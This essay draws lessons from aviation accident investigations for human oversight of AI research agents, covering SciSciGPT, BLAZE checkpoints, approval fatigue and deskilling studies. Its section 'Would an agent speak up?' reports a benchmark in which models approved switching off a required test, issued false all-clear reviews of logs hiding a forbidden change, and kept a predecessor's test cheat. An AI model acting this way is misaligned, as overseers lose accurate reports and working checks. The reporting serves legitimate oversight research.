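Before the first crash, the FAA did not understand what MCAS could do, partly because Boeing had not told it. By the time of the second, the agency had a fairly good explanation and an alarming estimate of the risk, but it was trusting pilots to manage until the fix was ready. In late 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and ordered the agency to review its assumptions about how pilots respond.

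### Fifteen thousand close encounters

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was following Route 4, an FAA route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to runway 33. The route's height limit there was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the east bank would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water.

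Controllers often relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and avoid them. The Army crew twice said that it had the jet in sight, but nothing on the recorders indicated that the crew knew a collision was coming. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes said he had another aircraft in sight before he had found it, if he knew it was far away. Homendy says the instructor on the accident flight had probably developed the same habit. This habit resembles the way airline pilots answer "set" to a checklist item without looking.

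The FAA had plenty of evidence of the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, according to the NTSB. Many of these encounters may have been harmless, because the radar data do not show whether the pilots were deliberately keeping clear of each other. But 85 times, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

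An automated FAA system also selected 874 encounters in the area for review between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken the rules.

These warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters through their airlines' safety programmes from February 2020 to October 2024, but these were among 16,116 reports related to the airport. ASRS had 33 reports of such encounters from 1988 to 2024, or fewer than one a year.

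One common measure, the rate of TCAS commands to climb or descend, did not cover the place where Route 4 passed under the approach, because TCAS gives no such commands below about 900 feet. By that measure the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. TCAS gives simpler traffic warnings at lower heights, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them for analysis.

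Controllers in the tower understood the problem without this analysis. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4 and marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA rejected the hotspots because it used that term for places on the ground. Members of the group recalled little explanation of why the route stayed where it was. Investigators found no evidence that the FAA had done the yearly reviews of helicopter charts that its own rules required.

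The Army had even less chance of finding the problem, because it did not monitor flight data from its helicopters. Defense Department policy required a monitoring programme, but an Army official said the department had declined to pay for it. FAA data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along that part of Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at least once. The Army had no near-miss records from the area.

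The FAA had also turned down a recommendation on better traffic displays, telling the NTSB in November 2024 that it would not extend its equipment requirements. Many aircraft must broadcast their position, but fewer can receive other aircraft's broadcasts. The recommendation concerned air tours and other small passenger operators, so accepting it would not have put receiving equipment on either aircraft in the collision. But in a simulation, a system of this kind would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received.

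In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB criticised the FAA for putting the route so close to the approach and for failing to review it regularly or act on recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation". Homendy said the board had talked about the limits of that method for "well over five decades", according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by ALPA, the union that represents PSA's pilots.

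Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts. Controllers had first suggested this more than a decade earlier. The FAA did have to consider police and medical helicopters, which needed another way through, but it acted so quickly after the collision that their needs seem unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

More reports would probably have made little difference, because the FAA had the power to move the route but did not use the reports it already had. The controllers knew about the danger but could not move the route themselves. Tower controllers said they felt comfortable reporting concerns, but some staff elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. The board has now made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, according to NTSB's *Systemic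 Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The FAA may reject these too.

### What made flying safe?

Better engineering explains much of aviation's safety record. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced, and modern navigation gives crews a much better idea of where they are. Airliners in good working order used to fly into hillsides regularly, but this has become rare since airlines installed systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Accident rates fell steeply in the 1960s, before confidential reporting or crew resource management existed, so neither can explain that drop.

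But engineers and airlines often acted because of an accident. The 1974 TWA crash led the FAA to require the first terrain warning systems and helped create ASRS. After an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry TCAS. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* (2025) reports that people in the industry think such systems have reduced collisions but find the effect hard to quantify. It would be even harder to divide the credit between the engineers who built TCAS and the investigators and legislators who got it into cockpits.

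How well equipment works also depends on how crews use it. In 2010 the crew of an Airblue Airbus A321 ignored terrain warnings for about a minute before the plane flew into hills near Islamabad, killing all 152 people on board. The higher accident rate of African airlines' jets also suggests that how crews use equipment matters.

Investigation and confidential reporting can't explain the airlines' safety record by themselves. In the United States, the NTSB also investigates private flying accidents, and private pilots can send reports to ASRS. Yet private flying has roughly one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours flown, far more than the airlines. Private pilots usually fly alone, in simpler aircraft, with less training and no airline monitoring their flights.

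In the late 1990s, the US government and the aviation industry set out to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years by studying past accidents and choosing the most promising remedies. They reported that the risk of death had fallen by 83 per cent by 2008. Some remedies were better equipment, including improved terrain warnings, and others were changes in training and procedures. There was no comparison group, and some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The result still supports the modest claim that these institutions help airlines choose the right improvements and adopt them sooner, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the safety record this explains.

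On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck after landing at LaGuardia, killing both pilots. It was the third major commercial aviation accident in the United States in 15 months, according to *LaGuardia Crash Bolsters Case for Using AI in Air Control Towers* (Whitley, Lee and Philip, 2026). A warning system failed to alert the controllers, partly because the truck had no transponder to broadcast its position. Three accidents are too few to show that American aviation has become worse at learning. But the long run of safe years before them was weaker evidence of good safety management than it seemed, because most of the close encounters over the Potomac happened during those years.

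## Who decides at each step of research done with AI agents?

The FAA knew that some of its controllers wanted the helicopter route over the Potomac moved, but in research done with AI agents, the person with authority may not know there was anything to decide. An agent that turns a one-line request into a finished chart makes many choices, and most of them look like routine work.

### Seven decisions and their cockpit counterparts

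Most projects involve the seven decisions below, though rarely in such a neat order. The times are rough and vary a lot between fields.

| Research decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | Is a correct answer known? | Comparable cockpit decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Weeks or months | Yes, but the time and money are gone | No | Choosing a destination: months ahead, changeable, and the schedule gives the answer |
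| Hypothesis | Days or weeks | Yes, cheaply before testing | No | Diagnosing a fault: seconds or minutes, and a wrong guess can be fatal, but there is a real cause to find |
| Design | Days or weeks | Yes, until data collection starts | Partly, where standard methods exist | Planning route and fuel: an hour or so, changeable until departure, with set rules |
| Costly or hazardous action | Usually hours or days | Often not | The safety limits may be, but not the result | Stopping or continuing at V1: about a second, irreversible, mostly settled in advance |
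| Analysis | Hours or days | Yes, if the data survive | Sometimes | Setting the flaps: minutes, correctable until take-off, with a known right setting |
| Interpretation | Days or months | Yes, until others build on it | Rarely | Deciding which instrument to believe: seconds, hard to recover from, but the aircraft has a true speed |
| Publication | Weeks, or less if rivals are close | Only partly | No | Landing or going around: seconds, reversible almost until touchdown, with numerical limits |

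The biggest difference between aviation and research is the time available for decisions. Unlike a captain nearing V1, a research group can nearly always leave a decision until the next morning, so lack of time is seldom a good reason to let an agent decide alone. A laboratory robot about to mix reactive chemicals is an exception, and fixed limits on its actions make sense, as they do in an aircraft's controls.

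People can easily repeat an analysis, but they can't undo a decision that uses up something irreplaceable, such as a tissue sample destroyed in an experiment. This difference is a reason to put human decisions just before steps that consume something or send results to other people, instead of spacing them evenly through a project.

### What SciSciGPT decided for itself

Wang's team built SciSciGPT to study how science works. *SciSciGPT* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system repeated a 2019 study that Wang co-wrote. That study found that papers by larger teams receive more citations but are less disruptive, meaning they do less to displace earlier work in their field.

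The system has five agents. One manages the project, three handle literature, data and analysis, and the fifth evaluates the others' work. The researchers uploaded a screenshot of the original chart and asked the system to interpret it, redo the analysis with its own database and draw a similar chart.

The managing agent requested each article's team size, citations and disruption score from the database agent. The database agent found the right tables, wrote a query and extracted more than nine million papers. The evaluating agent gave this work 0.95 out of 1, so the managing agent passed the data to the analysis agent, which drew the chart. The chart also scored high enough to continue, and the analysis agent then calculated correlations. The result showed the same trade-off as the original. No person intervened between the request and the final answer.

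The agents made several choices that a researcher might have wanted to discuss. The original chart showed median citations, but the managing agent asked for the mean, which a few highly cited papers can pull upwards. It limited the chart to teams of one to ten people. It also used each paper's total citations, which favour older papers, although the database had counts for the first five and ten years after publication.

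The two lines on the chart cover different sets of papers, about 9.0 million for citations and about 6.2 million for disruption. The disruption line leaves out half of the single-author papers but only 29 per cent of those with ten authors. The developers, not the agents, had also limited the database to American papers to save computing power.

None of this changed the overall pattern, but the researchers already knew what the chart should look like. With a new question, they would have had no original chart for comparison.

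### Progress by score

The agents have instructions to continue if a step scores 0.8 or more, consider minor adjustments at 0.5 to 0.7, and seriously consider going back below 0.5. In another test, SciSciGPT drew a network of research collaborations between Ivy League universities. The evaluating agent gave the first version 0.75, which falls between two of these bands, and suggested changes to the labels and lines. After two more attempts, it gave the chart 0.85. The managing agent decided from that score that the work was finished, a decision a supervisor would normally make.

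Three experts checked the evaluating agent's work in both tests. On a five-point scale, they rated its assessments 4.98 for individual steps, 5.00 for whole tasks and 4.17 for charts. The agent had lowered one chart's score to 0.65 because the chart had no legend, although two of the experts thought the chart was clear enough. It also judged a university to be missing when the label was only partly hidden.

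The high marks are encouraging, but all the agents ran on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the evaluator may have missed the same errors as the agents it was checking. It also judged each step against the task set by the managing agent, so an analysis agent that correctly calculated the wrong kind of average could still get a high score. Today's much stronger models would probably read charts better, but that wouldn't fix the problem of judging a step against a task that was itself wrong.

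The developers also ran the Ivy League request five times. Four runs matched the developers' own collaboration counts. The fifth counted pairs of authors instead of papers, so a paper with three Harvard authors and three Princeton authors counted nine times. Both definitions are defensible, and the developers hadn't specified one in their request. When they spelled out the definitions, all five runs produced the same counts.

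A person who had run the request only once might never have noticed there was a choice. Shao and colleagues suggest that differences between runs could help reveal these hidden choices. That would be an easy way to find decision points nobody thought to list in advance, though it would miss any choice the model makes the same way every time.

In this version of SciSciGPT, people can ask follow-up questions and request corrections. The developers describe a more collaborative design for future versions, in which the agent would stop and ask for human judgment at critical points.

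### How much time is left after checking?

In a pilot study, three researchers did the same five tasks as SciSciGPT. One had not yet started a doctorate, one was a doctoral student and one was a postdoc. They could use general AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but not SciSciGPT. SciSciGPT took about 10 per cent of their average time. Three other postdocs rated the results. Average ratings ranged from 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5 for SciSciGPT and from 2.7 to 3.8 for the researchers.

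These results are promising, but the evidence is weak. Three people are too few to represent researchers in general, and they may have hurried. The developers chose the tasks and had prepared the database for this kind of work. The raters found SciSciGPT's documentation too detailed, so they could probably have guessed which results came from the system even if nobody told them.

The comparison also covers only the time to produce a result and leaves out the time to become confident in it. In Kellogg Insight's *Can a New GPT Accelerate Human–AI Collaboration in Science?* (2026), Yifan Qian, one of the developers, says the system documents its mistakes so carefully that it is more transparent than a human collaborator. But someone has to read that documentation, and experts who tried the system said that validating its results took substantial effort.

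One of them found that SciSciGPT had sometimes used only part of the data because its database agent had added an unnecessary LIMIT clause to the query, which caps the number of rows returned. Anyone who read the query could spot the problem in seconds, but someone who saw only a chart of the shortened data might never find it, because the chart could look normal.

Suppose a task takes a researcher 150 minutes and an agent 15. If the researcher reviews the result once, the agent saves time as long as the review takes less than 135 minutes. If the review finds a problem, the agent takes another 15 minutes to redo the work, and the researcher has to check everything again. With *n* rounds of work and review, the agent saves no time once *n* × (15 + review time per round) reaches 150 minutes. The break-even review time is 60 minutes per round for two rounds and 35 minutes for three.

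The assumptions in some ways understate the time an agent saves, because a researcher can do something else while it works, later reviews may go faster, and work done by hand also needs checking. Still, two corrections can cancel out a 90 per cent reduction in production time. People can keep the saving by checking less, which is a reason to be suspicious of time savings that look too good.

### Five checkpoints

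BLAZE, a research system described by Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, builds human decisions into the workflow. It has five checkpoints:

- **Topic:** is the question relevant, feasible and of a sensible scope?
- **Idea:** is the hypothesis new, does evidence support it, and what would it contribute?
- **Experiment:** how much computing will it need, and are the data sensitive?
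- **Submission:** does the evidence support the claims, and can others reproduce the work?
- **Ethics and authorship:** does the work give credit properly and disclose its results responsibly?

The project cannot move past a checkpoint without the required approval, and weak evidence or an unresolved objection can send it back to an earlier stage. The system logs who approved what, when and why, and which version of the work they saw. An auditor could later tell from the log exactly what evidence the approver had but, as with a ticked surgical checklist, not whether they had thought about it.

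The checkpoints match most of the decisions in the table, but there is none between approving the experiment and approving the paper. Most choices about analysis and interpretation come between those two approvals, including the kind SciSciGPT made when it used the mean. A reviewer might catch them at the submission check, but by then the reviewer is looking at a finished argument. It is also somewhat unclear who settles disagreements. The design gives the final word in many of them to "the PI or human controller", where PI means principal investigator, but one of the system's agents is also called the PI Agent.

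Yao and colleagues completed two research cases and a comparison with other systems' outputs, but acknowledge that these do not show a general improvement in reliability, efficiency or quality.

### A test of understanding and direction

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, start from what science is for. They argue that one of its essential aims is lasting human understanding, shared across a community and used for human ends. From this they derive a test with two parts:

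1. **Human understanding.** Researchers may delegate a task only if the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and challenge the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

The test allows more delegation in some fields than in others. In a systematic review, most of the understanding comes from combining the studies, so an AI can find and screen them. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people being studied is the method, so replacing the researcher changes the research. Checking that results reproduce is the easiest task to delegate, provided somebody already understands the work.

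Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate and less biased than human scientists, so the argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. They then answer five objections.

One objection is that people could die if researchers insist on understanding when AI could find a cure sooner without it. They reply that doctors can use a treatment that works in trials before anyone can explain it, as happened with general anaesthesia for more than a century. They would even let researchers skip the work of understanding in an extreme emergency. They admit that money spent on explaining a working treatment still can't go toward finding another.

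Another objection is that scientists already depend on experts whose work they can't check. The reply is that human experts understand their work, and colleagues can question them. If nobody understands an AI's result, the community has no such expert.

Another objection is that AI systems could count as members of the scientific community, so their understanding would be part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni answer that science serves human ends, so humans need to hold the understanding. They add that AI systems can't currently answer for their claims as scientists do, though this might change. This is their least persuasive reply, because it mostly restates the principle the objection questions.

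Some argue that people should still choose research questions even if a perfect AI could know human values and choose better ones. They compare this to an election. Even if a computer could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote. People form their values partly by deliberating, and a decision gets its authority from that process.

The final objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers, for example, could work out by hand what their statistical software calculates. They reply that in the past this knowledge usually passed to other people, such as the specialists who made the tools, while AI can take over both a task and the checking of it, leaving no one who understands either. This is probably their strongest reply, because it identifies something new about AI without assuming that AI is unreliable.

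Heidari and Mohseni are sceptical of rules that nobody can enforce, and no one can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. They would instead name a person responsible for each question and conclusion, and test that person's understanding in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers. If a reviewer asked why the team-size chart used the mean, a researcher who had only approved the chart would struggle to answer.

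The test of understanding covers the gap in BLAZE's checkpoints, but it often comes too late. By the time a researcher fails to answer a question at a conference, a sample may already be destroyed or a year's budget spent. Checkpoints are better suited to expensive and irreversible actions, while the test suits analysis and interpretation, which involve too many small choices to approve one by one.

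### Do people judge, or only approve?

The best recent evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software development. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All the developers used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did a lot of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They restricted what it could touch, discussed a plan with it, and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its log or noticed that it was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and some preferred to stop it and start again.

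Developers found the finished code harder to review because they hadn't written it. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts too. To save effort, some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others were stricter when more was at stake. One developer working on part of a larger system said, "I approve every single line."

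So these people did exercise judgment, but mostly where they thought it mattered. We can't tell from the interviews how many errors they missed, and the tools have improved a lot since mid-2025. Scientists may also find the job harder, because many research results have no equivalent of a software test.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. This is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It also relies partly on the developer interviews, and Samir Passi worked on both, so it adds less independent support than it might seem to.

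Their warning is still plausible, because airline crews tend to stop taking routine checklists seriously for much the same reason. A few checkpoints at serious decisions would probably get more attention than requests for permission at every step. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deliberate pauses that make people think, and rotating reviewers.

Some laboratories are working out their own rules. In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, Nicolas Schuck describes the policy his group adopted in 2026. Members write separate scripts to check an AI's output instead of asking the model to check itself, and they discuss openly where they used AI. As head of the lab, Schuck spends far less time with the data than his team does, and he has found it harder to judge how much to trust a result, though he thinks the openness helps. He describes only his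 own lab and gives no measure of whether it now makes fewer mistakes.

A more direct test would put errors into AI-assisted research and count how many of them scientists catch at a checkpoint. Yao and colleagues have registered a trial with 50 students that comes fairly close. It will test whether AI feedback helps people find major problems in research without leading them to raise more false alarms or copy the AI's mistakes.

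### Would an agent speak up?

A person at a checkpoint also depends on what the agents report. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 240 teamwork tasks, 23 of them based on accident and incident reports, including NTSB and ASRS records. In each task, a scripted teammate created a problem, such as pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The study scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so a low score meant poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability.

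The five leading models each passed at least 93 per cent of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, behaviour that crew resource management tries to teach. In another set of tasks, which resembled United flight 173, a senior teammate was absorbed in a minor problem while a deadline approached. The leading models' scores on these tasks ranged from 67 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 94 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

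Some models did worse in larger groups. Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required software test in 22 per cent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 per cent when four or more teammates backed the request. Fifteen neutral teammates had no such effect, so the pressure seems to have mattered more than the size of the group. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved the request.

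Some models had a different problem when reviewing a large team's work. The researchers asked models to check their teammates' logs, including one from which entries revealing a forbidden change had been deleted. A model gave a false all-clear if it opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never did this with one or four teammates, but with 16 they did it in 74 per cent of runs. Gemini 4 Argon did it in 6 per cent, and the two GPT models checked every log.

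In any project where one agent summarises the work of many others, a scientist who approves the summary may assume that an agent has checked everything. The leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so a simple remedy would be for software to confirm that the reviewing agent has opened every file before a person sees its report.

Models also had trouble with work they inherited. In some coding tasks, a model took over after an earlier one had cheated on a test. The leading models failed 56 of 165 such tasks, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. Sometimes the new model had noticed the cheat and left it in.

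The teammates in these simulations were scripted, and a real team might put more or less pressure on an agent. But the differences between models are large enough to matter when choosing one to review others' work. An agent's good behaviour towards one colleague is also poor evidence of how it will behave in a team of 16.

### What proof checking leaves to people

Mathematics offers the best chance of replacing human checking altogether. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 unsolved problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Many results came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

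For those results, nobody has to check the argument for a missing case or an invalid step, but the others still need that check. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). It withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

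According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers because a sign error had broken the argument in one and the other two relied on a related construction. The proof checker Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on such a mistake. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The withdrawals and revisions affected 2.4 per cent of the collection, counting only problems found in the first few days.

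Some of the revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected the statement of a result, clarified its assumptions or replaced an outdated reference. A proof checker can't do all of that. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Someone can also check a proof line by line and learn that a theorem is true without learning why, as Heidari and Mohseni point out, using the OpenAI release as an example. They compare this with the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. An AI's proof may not come with a strategy that a human understands.

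They would call such a result "verified" at first, and "understood" only once mathematicians can explain, defend and challenge it. A paper that relies on a result nobody understands should say so. They also want funders to pay for explaining these results, starting with those that many others depend on or whose failure would do the most damage.

People also have to decide which results to publish and how quickly. When OpenAI released more than 700 documents at once, a group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody in the field had asked for the work and called the release a display of power, not scholarship. The group urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and the Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted its statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and that correcting manuscripts was a normal part of research, 金融界 reported.

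Anyone can examine the published manuscripts, and OpenAI corrected the first errors quickly. But mathematicians may need years to understand the 722 manuscripts that a company can publish in a day. Releasing them in smaller groups, starting with the machine-checked results, would have given readers more time without keeping the proofs secret for long.

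## Can researchers who delegate work to AI still judge it?

Researchers have mostly gained the skills to check an agent's proof or analysis by doing such work themselves. An experienced scientist who hands the work to agents may lose those skills through lack of practice, as some airline pilots do, but still has earlier training to refresh. A student who has always had an agent may never acquire them, which Ong and colleagues call "never skilling" in their article on clinical AI. Such a student may not know what is missing.

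### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and was off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

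The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if AI caused the drop, it weakened an established skill.

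The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and the clinics got busier during it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been hurrying, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The drop was also largest at the two clinics with the highest rates beforehand, which could have had an unusually good few months.

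On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4 per cent. Either the software only partly made up for the skill they had lost, or something else was lowering the rate on all days. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of examinations before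 using AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate without AI had clearly changed.

This makes lasting damage less likely but does not rule it out. The result for the experienced doctors is still compatible with a drop of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

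Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could occur while doctors are using AI on other days and fade once they stop using it. Budzyń and colleagues think that regular use of AI may leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

An experiment with the general public fits this explanation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 667 American adults worked on fraction problems, about half of them with help from GPT-5, and then all did three more without it. Those who had used AI did worse on the final problems and were less persistent. The session took about 15 minutes, which is probably too short for them to have forgotten how to do fractions.

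Years of use might do more harm. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software for over a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost it. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors in only one study, the Polish one.

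### Learning with AI at hand

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, according to Scientific American. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

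The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check an agent's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one for those with AI, and probably learned by having to fix them themselves.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who let it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, and those who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent. Those who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, nearly as high as the group without AI. But only four to seven people used the assistant in each of these ways, and they chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

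The experiment lasted about an hour, and no participant needed Trio for their job. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an old model, and responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because agents leave people less to do, but they did not test this. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, supported the study, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

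Learners may do better if they try the work before they see the AI's version. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints to help others correct faulty solutions. About 45 per cent of the hints written without AI identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25 per cent when students had AI help from the start and 12.5 per cent when they wrote their own hint first and then revised it with AI. We can't tell from the experiment how well these students would later do alone, but trying the work first is an easy habit for a laboratory to adopt.

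### What we know about scientists

*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes the closest study to research itself, a 2026 experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues. Its 69 participants included researchers, students and professional developers, and each worked both with and without AI. With AI, median task completion more than doubled, but the median score on technical questions about the resulting code fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent. Many laboratories would accept that trade-off. The technical questions tested how well participants understood one program, not whether they were losing the ability to program.

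There is no direct evidence on whether working scientists lose their judgment when they delegate work to AI. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth writes that such evidence may never exist, at least for scientific writing. Someone would have to randomly assign established scientists to write their own grant applications or have AI write them, then follow their careers for a decade.

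Claims that AI is deskilling scientists therefore rely on evidence from other professions. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, warns of deskilling among junior researchers and cites Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers. The inference is reasonable for data analysis, which is largely programming, but much weaker for noticing that a cell culture looks wrong or that a hypothesis is dull.

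Researchers' own accounts mostly show why they are worried. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of PhD researchers, points out that tasks such as data analysis produce results and also teach students to evaluate evidence. AI can speed up the work but weaken the learning. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) quotes online comments about people "blindly following procedures to analyze data", and one from a researcher who uses AI to write analysis code because they are not an expert programmer. Such comments show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

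### Five proposals from medicine and aviation

Ong's team of eye doctors and three members of Lufthansa's flight safety department offers five proposals for keeping doctors competent as AI spreads. Their opinion piece came out before the Norwegian trial, so its case for skill loss in medicine depends heavily on the Polish study and on aviation. The proposals could still be sensible precautions, and some suit research better than others.

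One proposal is that doctors handle a minimum number of cases without AI and hospitals measure the results, since nobody can detect a decline without a baseline. This would work well for repeated laboratory tasks. A biologist could count the cells in one of every fifty images by eye, and the laboratory could track how often the count was right. It suits theoretical work less well, because a physicist may do only a few long derivations a year, no two alike, and one bad derivation would be little evidence that the physicist had got worse.

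They would also perhaps restrict AI until trainees have basic skills. Trainees could build these skills by repeating a classic experiment or proving a standard theorem. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students run experiments even when a model has already predicted the outcome. Basic skills are harder to define for people who work across fields. A biologist who will never be a programmer may sensibly let AI write the code, but will then have trouble checking it.

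Such restrictions are also hard to enforce. Requarth's graduate programme voted to prohibit AI for thesis proposals and dissertations, knowing it could not police this. He calls the ban a way to signal that students should do this thinking themselves at least once.

The third proposal is AI literacy, meaning that doctors should know roughly how the systems work, where they fail and how they can be biased. *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI* (2026) proposes something similar for researchers, including "critical discernment" of what AI produces. AI literacy is worth teaching, but it can't replace knowledge of the subject. The expert who found the unnecessary LIMIT clause in SciSciGPT's query needed to understand databases, not language models. Pilots have an additional advantage because automatic landing systems come with stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind.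 Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can give generative AI comparable limits.

Simulated failures may be the proposal best suited to research. Hospitals would run exercises in which the AI is wrong, and would sometimes switch it off without warning to see how staff cope. A lab could do this easily, because a mistake in a practice analysis harms nobody and most research can wait a day. The head of a lab might swap two sample labels in a practice data set, or give a theorist a proof with one false step. However, models change within months, so exercises based on last year's failures could teach people to look for the wrong things.

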